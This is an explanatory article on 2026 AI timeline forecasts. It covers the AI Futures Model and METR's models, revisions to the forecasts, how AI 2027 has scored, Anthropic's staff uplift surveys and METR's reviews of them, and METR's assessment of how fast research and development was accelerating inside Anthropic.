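The stage ends at artificial superintelligence, which must exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. In some simulations, the step from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, the intelligence explosion stalls and the company has to wait for more computing power. The model estimates such general abilities only very roughly from the AI's research ability, a weakness critics raised again in November 2026.

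### Why full coding automation moved three to five years later

With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder at December 2031. This is just over three years later than the old time-horizon method gave with exponential growth, and almost five years later than it gave with superexponential growth. The authors broke down the five-year difference, which compares the two superexponential versions:

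| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The two years in the top row come partly from correcting the old model's assumption that software research never gets harder, and partly from lower intermediate speed-ups. The bug accounts for only half of the correction to those speed-ups. The other half reflects a more optimistic rule that the authors chose deliberately.

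New evidence accounted for a small part of the delay. About 0.6 years came from the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. Even this is debatable, because the comparison ignored Claude Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% horizon. The forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new observations did.

Many people nevertheless took the revision as news about AI, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own forecasts had always differed from the model's. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028. Lifland had added time for mistakes he had not yet found, and in December 2025 he was glad he had. He adjusted the new model's median for Automated Coder in the same way, from late 2030 to 2032.

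### Deriving the returns parameter

The returns parameter r follows from a short growth equation, which METR's model also uses. Let S be software efficiency and E the research effort each month. Then

rate of increase of S = E × S^(1 − β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is zero, constant effort makes S grow by the same percentage every month, as the AI 2027 timelines model implicitly assumed. If β is above zero, constant effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

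Adding up the effort over time, and ignoring the small amount at the start, gives

S^β = β × total effort to date

Doubling the total effort therefore doubles S^β, which multiplies S by 2^(1/β). That is 1/β doublings of efficiency, so r = 1/β.

In the simplest case, where AIs do all the research on fixed computing power, E is proportional to S. The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(1 − β). Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − 1) times as long, or equivalently 2^(1/r − 1).

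AI 2027's take-off model used an r of 1.56 in one place and 2.77 in another. At 1.56, each doubling takes 78% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next two take 4.7 and 3.6 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 25 months. The formula reaches infinity two months later, though real software would hit some limit first.

If improvements in taste are the only source of progress, the AI Futures Model's median settings correspond to an r of about 0.79, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling again takes six months, the next two take 7.2 and 8.7 months, and the first ten take more than 13 years in total.

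The modelers attribute most of the difference between the two models to a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. They based this estimate on how quickly AI had gone from matching the weakest human performance to matching the strongest on a range of measures, but they were far from certain of it. In 38% of simulations the doublings still got faster, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in AI 2027.

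The calculation that gives a 13-year take-off for an r of 0.79 holds computing power constant. It shouldn't be read as a forecast, because companies keep buying chips and better coding still helps a little. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow Automated Coder within three years. Lifland's own forecast was 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

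### METR's eight parameters

In February 2026 METR published Thomas Kwa's simpler model, which took about 15 hours to build and write up. Kwa mainly objected to the AI Futures Model's dependence on time horizon, which he considered too poorly defined to show whether its growth is superexponential. His model drops time horizon altogether and asks what fraction of AI research tasks AI can automate. The central equation is

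rate of increase of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the fraction of tasks that AI can do. People work only on the other tasks, so if AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

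Readers can roughly reproduce the result by hand. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. At the middle of his ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, the increase takes 5.7 years and ends in late 2031. The full model also includes slower growth in staff and chips after 2029, ideas getting harder to find, and help from automation. Its headline median for more than 99% automation is late 2032.

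The date depends heavily on the shape of the S-curve. Kwa thought that going from 50% to 73% automation could take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. With the other inputs unchanged, the same hand calculation gives early 2029 for 4.5 times and mid-2034 for 67 times. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, this parameter and β delay the date most, while the others have modest effects. Both would have to be high to push the median past 2036.

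Labour's share of research has little effect on the forecast date, because automation multiplies labour while the company's purchases multiply compute, so research speeds up either way. Kwa put the share between 0.12 and 0.35, while Greenblatt used 0.55 to convert uplift into an overall speed-up. These figures are not directly comparable, because Kwa's applies to adding workers and Greenblatt's to making them faster. In the AI Futures Model, the gain in coding measured as faster workers is roughly the square root of the gain measured as extra workers. If that holds for research in general, Greenblatt's 0.55 becomes about 0.28 in Kwa's terms, which is within Kwa's range.

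Anthropic's 40x may instead refer to having 40 times as many workers. Under this conversion, that would be equivalent to a serial acceleration of about 6.3x, close to the 5.3x that Greenblatt says is needed to double progress.

Kwa deliberately left out anything that would make the feedback loop run away, so his model has no superexponential growth, no separate research taste and no full automation. If AIs did all the research, with the number of copies growing in step with efficiency, r would be α/β in his equation, or about 0.33 at the middle of his ranges. The loop is even weaker in his actual model, because people always remain the bottleneck. Yet in most simulations AI research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Growth in computing power contributes more to this than growth in labour, so a forecaster can expect enormous change within ten years without believing in an intelligence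 explosion. Someone who expects investment in chips to stall should expect less change.

METR's model cannot forecast take-off, as Kwa acknowledges. It leaves out research taste, so it cannot represent AI that picks experiments far better than any person. It also cannot give a date for Automated Coder in the strict sense, because it always leaves some coding to people. The AI Futures Model avoids this by letting its coding curve level off at 105% and treating 100% as complete. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Project answers that a ceiling of exactly 100% would be unrealistic, because it would mean people always stay better than AI at some important coding task.

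Neither model accounts for how a growing economy could increase investment in AI. Both are also hard to test against the past because AI automated so little research before 2025.

### What moved the medians in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in the following year. In April, the *Q1 2026 timelines update* moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also made their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier.

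Most of this came from evidence. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measure with a steeper trend, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. He cited the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6, but the change was a judgement about what the milestone requires. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, so the change was worth about six months at his new doubling time.

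The August update changed the method substantially but barely moved the dates. Its main addition was a three-parameter model that forecasts coding uplift directly. The part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially, so an uplift of 2x becomes 3x after one doubling, 5x after two and 9x after three. Kokotajlo's median settings were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at Automated Coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts Automated Coder in spring 2028.

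Changing the inputs one at a time shows where the uncertainty lies:

| Changed setting | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32x needed at the milestone | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | April 2030 |

The threshold, which was much debated for time horizons, now matters much less, while present uplift and its growth rate matter more. To estimate the growth rate, Kokotajlo started with surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. Taken literally, this means a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. Staff who overrate their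 productivity do not necessarily distort the growth rate, but they do if they overrate it more over time.

The group also tried extrapolating revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizon all gave him nearly the same date. I would give this less weight than he does, because he chose the parameters for all three methods while already holding a view about the answer. The group's members acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. In the same update, they added to their model the time needed to retrain an AI before it benefits from new algorithms, which made very fast take-offs less likely.

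The forecasts moved much further in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's findings from inside Anthropic. They took these to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The margin Lifland had added for unknown errors now seemed to have been in the wrong direction.

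The group used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Gain in research uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | during 2027 |
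| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these six pieces of evidence draw on the same company's internal figures, so they are not all independent. The last method is the hardest to trust. It keeps the old parameters and discards every simulation that does not match the observed speed-up. Because the model gave what happened a probability of less than 4%, the model itself may be wrong, and the few remaining runs may be poor guides to what comes next. The method would be right if the model were sound and the world had followed one of its less likely paths. Requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May as well moved the predicted dates later. The authors looked for the cause of the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

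In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that automated research may be speeding up but disputes that this is evidence for superintelligence arriving soon. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often agree that AI will automate AI research, but think that progress in other fields will stall because data is lacking or success is hard to define. METR's new evidence is about how AI speeds up AI research, so it does not help settle whether they are right. The AI Futures Model treats AI that beats top experts in every field as a later point on the same path, so evidence of faster AI research automatically moves the forecast for such AI earlier. This is a good objection to the group's estimate of a 35% to 65% chance of such AI before 2028, but it is much weaker against the group's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

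Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more experiment compute as AI made them more productive. If experiment compute grew to twice its trend level, that alone would give a 1.24x overall speed-up under Greenblatt's formula, so AI's labour would account for less of the total speed-up. Mowshowitz thinks the revision went in the right direction but somewhat too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

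Changes to the model caused the large delay in the December 2025 forecasts, and new evidence caused most of the move back towards earlier dates in 2026. The November forecasts were close to the dates in AI 2027, but this does not show that the original timelines model was right. That model produced its early date partly because it had a bug and lacked an assumption about diminishing returns.

### How AI 2027 has scored

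Because the scenario contained dated numbers, its authors could grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario's pace. A score of 100% means the quantity moved as fast as predicted, and 50% means it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At that pace, the take-off that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July new data had raised the score to about 75%.

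The overall figure depends on how one averages the predictions. Grouping them into categories first gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, the authors preferred the lower figures, even though the higher ones would have made their predictions look better.

Benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average in February, but AI's uplift to research had advanced at only about 17% of the predicted pace. This was a bad miss because uplift drives the whole scenario. Part of the gap arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start, which put actual uplift behind the prediction from the first day. The scenario also expected the Chinese government to have consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there was no sign of that. The authors were most wrong about how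 prominent AI would be in the public mind. The leading developer's revenue was at 80% of the predicted pace in February but later overtook the prediction.

AI 2027's forecast of time horizons may be less accurate than the benchmarks suggest. Naam compared it with OpenAI's records of real internal tasks and found that the length of task AI could complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 implied. The comparison covers only four months at one company, but it casts doubt on the forecast's growth rate as well as its level.

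In December 2025 Kokotajlo made another testable prediction, that progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. By November 2026 progress had sped up instead, and the group judged AI's contribution to the pace of research, or uplift, to be five months ahead of the scenario. In February, uplift had been the scenario's worst score. AI had become more useful since then, but the group had also replaced its own estimates of uplift with METR's assessment, which drew on data from inside Anthropic.

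## Anthropic's staff surveys and METR's review of them

AI companies learn how much AI helps their researchers largely by surveying them. Anthropic has used its staff's answers to estimate this uplift and to judge whether a new model could automate research and so needs stronger precautions. In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed one of these surveys and found that much of the reassurance Anthropic drew from the answers could have been due to the questions it asked.

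### Sixteen people and a box marked "unlikely"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed the catastrophic risks from all the company's models and rated the risk from automated research "very low". Anthropic's most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had already maxed out most of the company's automated tests of research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

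Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher (an "L4" inside the company), it could not automate AI research. Anthropic also treats AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields because it believes it understands AI research best. It therefore expected that if the model could not automate AI research, it could not automate those fields either.

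The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The results would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 people had believed the chance was 30%, which few people would call very low.

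Anthropic also told staff what their answers were for. It titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level it was trying to rule in or out, and explained this purpose in the first line. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought the wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it did not object to telling them the purpose.

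Five of the 16 nevertheless chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR more accurately reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

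Clarifying a misread question is good practice, but Anthropic did so only for people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misread it, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, but nobody checked, so the corrections could move the result only toward lower risk. METR considered this a minor problem. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

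### Why METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) graded each issue by severity. A significant issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a critical issue would probably change it.

| Problem | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
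| Staff may judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant |
| Anthropic does not argue for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
| The title and table heading point towards a reassuring answer | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers | Minor |
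| Only 16 people took part | Minor |

METR found no critical issues, but if it had seen only the original Risk Report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had also run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, capability-index results and details of how staff used it. This information helped, but METR still needed the evidence from outside Anthropic to be confident in the conclusion.

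METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but criticised the case Anthropic made for it. The public evidence that made up for the weaknesses in that case existed only because Anthropic had released the model, and much of it arrived after the company had made its decision. Outsiders would have no such evidence about a model that stayed inside the company.

Mythos Preview was close to that situation, since only selected partners could use it. Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about the model. One thought it could already replace an L4, and four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it did not do so.

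A later survey about Mythos Preview divided the L4's job into separate abilities. Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that staff gave the model nearly even odds of handling ambiguous week-long tasks within three months and thought it would probably manage well-defined ones. Most did not expect it to fully replace an L4. These answers are more useful than a single yes or no because they show which abilities the model still lacks and how soon staff expect it to gain them.

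METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything from the text. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a whole review. It published two versions of its review, one covering the Risk Report as METR first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections. METR recommends the first, the only one that includes the miscounted answer among its findings.

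### The poll behind the 4x figure

The 4x uplift in the Mythos Preview system card came from a separate poll in March 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later provided some details missing from the system card. The company asked 130 employees from across its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median estimate was about 4x.

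Restricting the question to projects that people would have done anyway improves on simply asking about productivity, since it excludes tools that people made only because AI made them easy to build. But it doesn't clearly exclude the extra charts and tests that people add to ordinary projects for the same reason, so the answers may still be closer to the speed-up on current work than to serial labour acceleration.

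In the smaller survey about Opus 4.6, staff estimates varied widely, from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x. People in similar jobs may actually benefit by such different amounts, but they may also be interpreting the question differently.

Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4x. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and that METR has found developers overestimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

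### Perceived and measured speed

The best-known evidence of overestimation is METR's randomised trial from the first half of 2025, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes in detail. Sixteen experienced developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists on major open-source projects, most of them an hour or two long. They forecast how long each task would take before METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it, so any habit of underestimating tasks affected both groups of tasks equally.

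Compared with the forecasts, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

METR checked many other explanations for the slowdown. Developers had used AI in 84% of the screen recordings from tasks where it was allowed. They left only 13 tasks unfinished, split evenly between the two groups, so they had not just abandoned the tedious ones. Some had experimented with AI more than they normally would, which may have slowed them down. But developers were still slower on tasks where they reported using AI as normal, though by a smaller margin.

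The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were far weaker than the models at Anthropic a year later, and fewer than half had used the coding tool Cursor before. But the study still shows that skilled people could do this work for weeks and be wrong about whether AI was helping.

The size of that error isn't enough to correct the 4x estimate, because the result depends on whether the error is a fixed number of percentage points or a fixed proportion of working time. The developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had added 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. An uplift of 4x means a 75% cut in working time. If Anthropic's staff overstated their savings by the same 39 points, the true cut was 36% and the uplift was about 1.6x. If they underestimated their working time by the same proportion as the developers, the uplift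 was about 2.7x. The first result happens to be close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x, and the second would be much more alarming.

METR ran another trial in late 2025, which produced the 1.04x to 1.2x that Kokotajlo considered. But developers had become reluctant to work without AI, which weakens this kind of trial. If AI makes a developer 1.1 times faster on five tasks and 5 times faster on another five, and the developer refuses to risk doing the second five by hand, only the first five enter the trial, and it measures an uplift of 1.1x. Kwa reports that developers' preference for AI has since become strong enough to rule out a randomised trial. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because the tasks done without it take so much longer than those done with it.

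For a broader and cheaper measure, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked about the value of their work as well as their speed. One question asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and another asked how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

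The median speed-up was 3x, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. METR had expected an even larger gap. An academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build an unimportant website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9x, even if AI doesn't help with the rest of the week's work. Much of Anthropic's 4x could in principle come from similar low-value work.

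Respondents also struggled with the finer distinctions. The question about copies, which resembles parallel labour acceleration, should have produced larger numbers than the one about months, but it did not clearly do so. Another question, about the fraction of their work's value, was meant to produce nearly the same answer as the one about months, but the answers differed noticeably. Even if a company carefully defines serial labour acceleration, its staff may give answers about something vaguer.

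METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The 2025 trial may have made their estimates more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect and underestimate their gains. AI may also be less useful for their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

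These results also have a selection problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. Response rates were much higher among METR's staff and their contacts.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

Measuring output avoids having to ask staff how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per person each day as they had before coding agents. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In July Kwa worked out what the figure could still imply about serial labour acceleration among researchers.

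He divided a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and began with a Cobb–Douglas function:

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^β × (increase in other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half and assumed AI does not help with other work. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

Kwa then used a CES function to vary how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. For each elasticity, he worked out what else must be true for code output to have risen 8-fold:

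| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift barely changes with how easily code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers move time from coding to that work. AI must then have sped up coding enormously to produce 8 times as much code in fewer hours. If code substitutes easily for other work, researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. The effects cancel so closely partly by luck, since the cancellation is almost exact when output rises by a factor of e² (about 7.4) and would be less exact for a much larger or smaller increase.

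The result is far more sensitive to β. Kwa set it to one half because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, the Cobb–Douglas estimate would be the cube root of 8, or 2x. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after coding agents arrived.

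Kwa also considered the possibility that AI mainly speeds up low-stakes code. Here he assumed that important code gets a much smaller speed-up and that neither kind can easily replace the other. For shares of low-stakes work that he considered plausible, the uplift fell to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

All these estimates treat a line of code in 2026 as equivalent to an earlier one, which is doubtful because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers who were allowed to use AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Adjusting by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the 8x to 4.4x and the uplift from the low-stakes version to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

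Researchers may also produce code that hardly matters, such as code for a diagram of all the tasks in a project. The economic model already allows for some of this by treating each additional piece of code as less valuable. But it assumes that people divide their time in the way that most helps research. If they write code because working with AI is fun, the volume of code overstates its value.

Kwa replies that verbosity probably cannot explain more than a factor of two. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It later reached 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level, though the newer models did not seem much more verbose than the ones they replaced. This is a good answer on verbosity, but it does not rule out growth in unneeded code.

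Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, found an uplift of 2x plausible but thought that Kwa had inferred too much from a single metric. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave perhaps 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest model then gives an uplift of about 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's April guess. Rush also questioned which employees the 8x figure describes, since an increase that came largely from people who build products would be weaker evidence about research.

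Some considerations raise the estimate. For example, if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the simplest estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. After weighing all this, Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5x from coding agents alone. The evidence supports his conclusion that code volume is hard to reconcile with no uplift at all. Its support for an uplift above 2x is much weaker, because modest and plausible changes to β, verbosity or the share of useless code each bring the estimate close to 2x, and together they bring it well below.

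An uplift of 2.5x would still not double Anthropic's overall pace. Kwa estimates that doubling it would take an uplift of about 3.5x, using Greenblatt's exponents for labour and experiment compute. He does not include Greenblatt's allowance for larger training runs, which raises the requirement to 5.3x. With that allowance, an uplift of 2.5x would make overall progress only about 1.4x as fast. Kwa still finds the situation alarming, because computing power is also growing quickly and a threshold based on AI's contribution alone leaves out that growth.

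### What a better survey would ask

METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and carefully defining the quantity being asked about. For questions about risk, it recommends neutral wording and letting respondents either enter any percentage or choose an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%. A company should also say what access respondents had to the model and for how long. If it follows up to clarify answers, it should do so with everyone or with a random selection, so that mistakes in either direction are equally likely to be corrected.

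METR and Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, disagree somewhat about whom to survey. METR wants a large enough sample and would give priority to managers and productivity researchers, who have more reason to compare the value of employees' work with what the company spends on AI tools. Greenblatt cares less about an unbiased sample and would most like to hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting. These employees would make fewer mistakes about the definition, which matters given how METR's respondents handled its questions. But they are also more likely to have a settled view about how soon AI will automate research, which could influence their estimate of today's uplift. The two groups' answers would be most useful if a company reported them separately.

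Some questions could test people's estimates against their choices. METR's respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but the question was hypothetical, and employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. METR suggests actually taking AI away from some participants for a month, and asking employers how much compensation they would need to give it up. Companies could also report measures that do not depend on impressions, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on each input to research.

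Greenblatt would prefer a third party to run the surveys and interviews, partly because Anthropic does not seem very interested in doing them carefully, and partly so that results could be compared across companies. An outside surveyor would also have less of a stake in whether a model crosses the company's threshold. This advantage would shrink if the company could veto publication, as Anthropic could with METR's review.

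METR would like to repeat its survey inside the major AI companies and to survey the same people again over time. Its first respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. If they report 4 then, either AI will have improved faster than they expected or they will have changed how they judge it. With their earlier answers on record, METR could ask them which.

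## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR could check Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6 partly against public experience of the model, but by the summer of 2026 Anthropic had stronger models that only its own staff could use. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team studied the company's internal records to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development there. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

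METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, how much of any speedup AI had caused, and whether a bottleneck would soon prevent further acceleration. It had reason to expect little acceleration, because progress depends partly on ever larger training runs and ideas get harder to find. Other inputs would therefore have to grow remarkably for the overall pace to jump.

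### Records, interviews and the right to redact

The METR team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks with the amounts that AI agents had spent on them, its training compute figures, and records of how efficiently it trained and ran its models. It also shared information on headcount, which employees were behind which advances, how much code was merged, spending on AI agents, and research that AI had done by itself. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of this list because Anthropic redacted the detailed version.

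METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed on the scope in advance and left out particularly sensitive topics. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most about measuring the company's acceleration. They collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the findings. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

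METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 in the spring, but this time it analysed Anthropic's own scores for the unreleased models. It neither asked for nor received access to those models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR would have had trouble noticing if Anthropic had run a benchmark badly.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms were close to what METR had asked for after the spring review.

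### Comparing two slopes

METR measured the pace of progress mainly with the AECI. Like the public index, it uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In a common form of the method,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, along with a number, a, that describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because the method estimates all these numbers together, it can estimate the ability of a model that Anthropic ran on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link this version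 to the public index, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

The formula also shows why the strongest models' abilities are the hardest to estimate. If a is 1, a rise in score from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of ability, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.7. A little noise on a nearly saturated benchmark can therefore change a strong model's estimated ability a lot, and the strongest models largely determine the recent slope.

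METR compared how fast the scores grew before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The progress Anthropic made in 12 months would have taken about 23 months at the old rate (interval 18 to 34 months).

The interval does not cover every way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave anything from 1.1x, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x and offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9x exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would favor the estimate based on Anthropic's models alone.

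METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the statistical result. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The team still disagreed, and they were less sure what the acceleration meant for broader, vaguer work.

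### What the unreleased models added

METR's analysis included three unreleased models, which it knew only by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also knew when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place all three on the same timeline as the public models.

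The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a 1.7x acceleration. METR's figure was higher because it included data from these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

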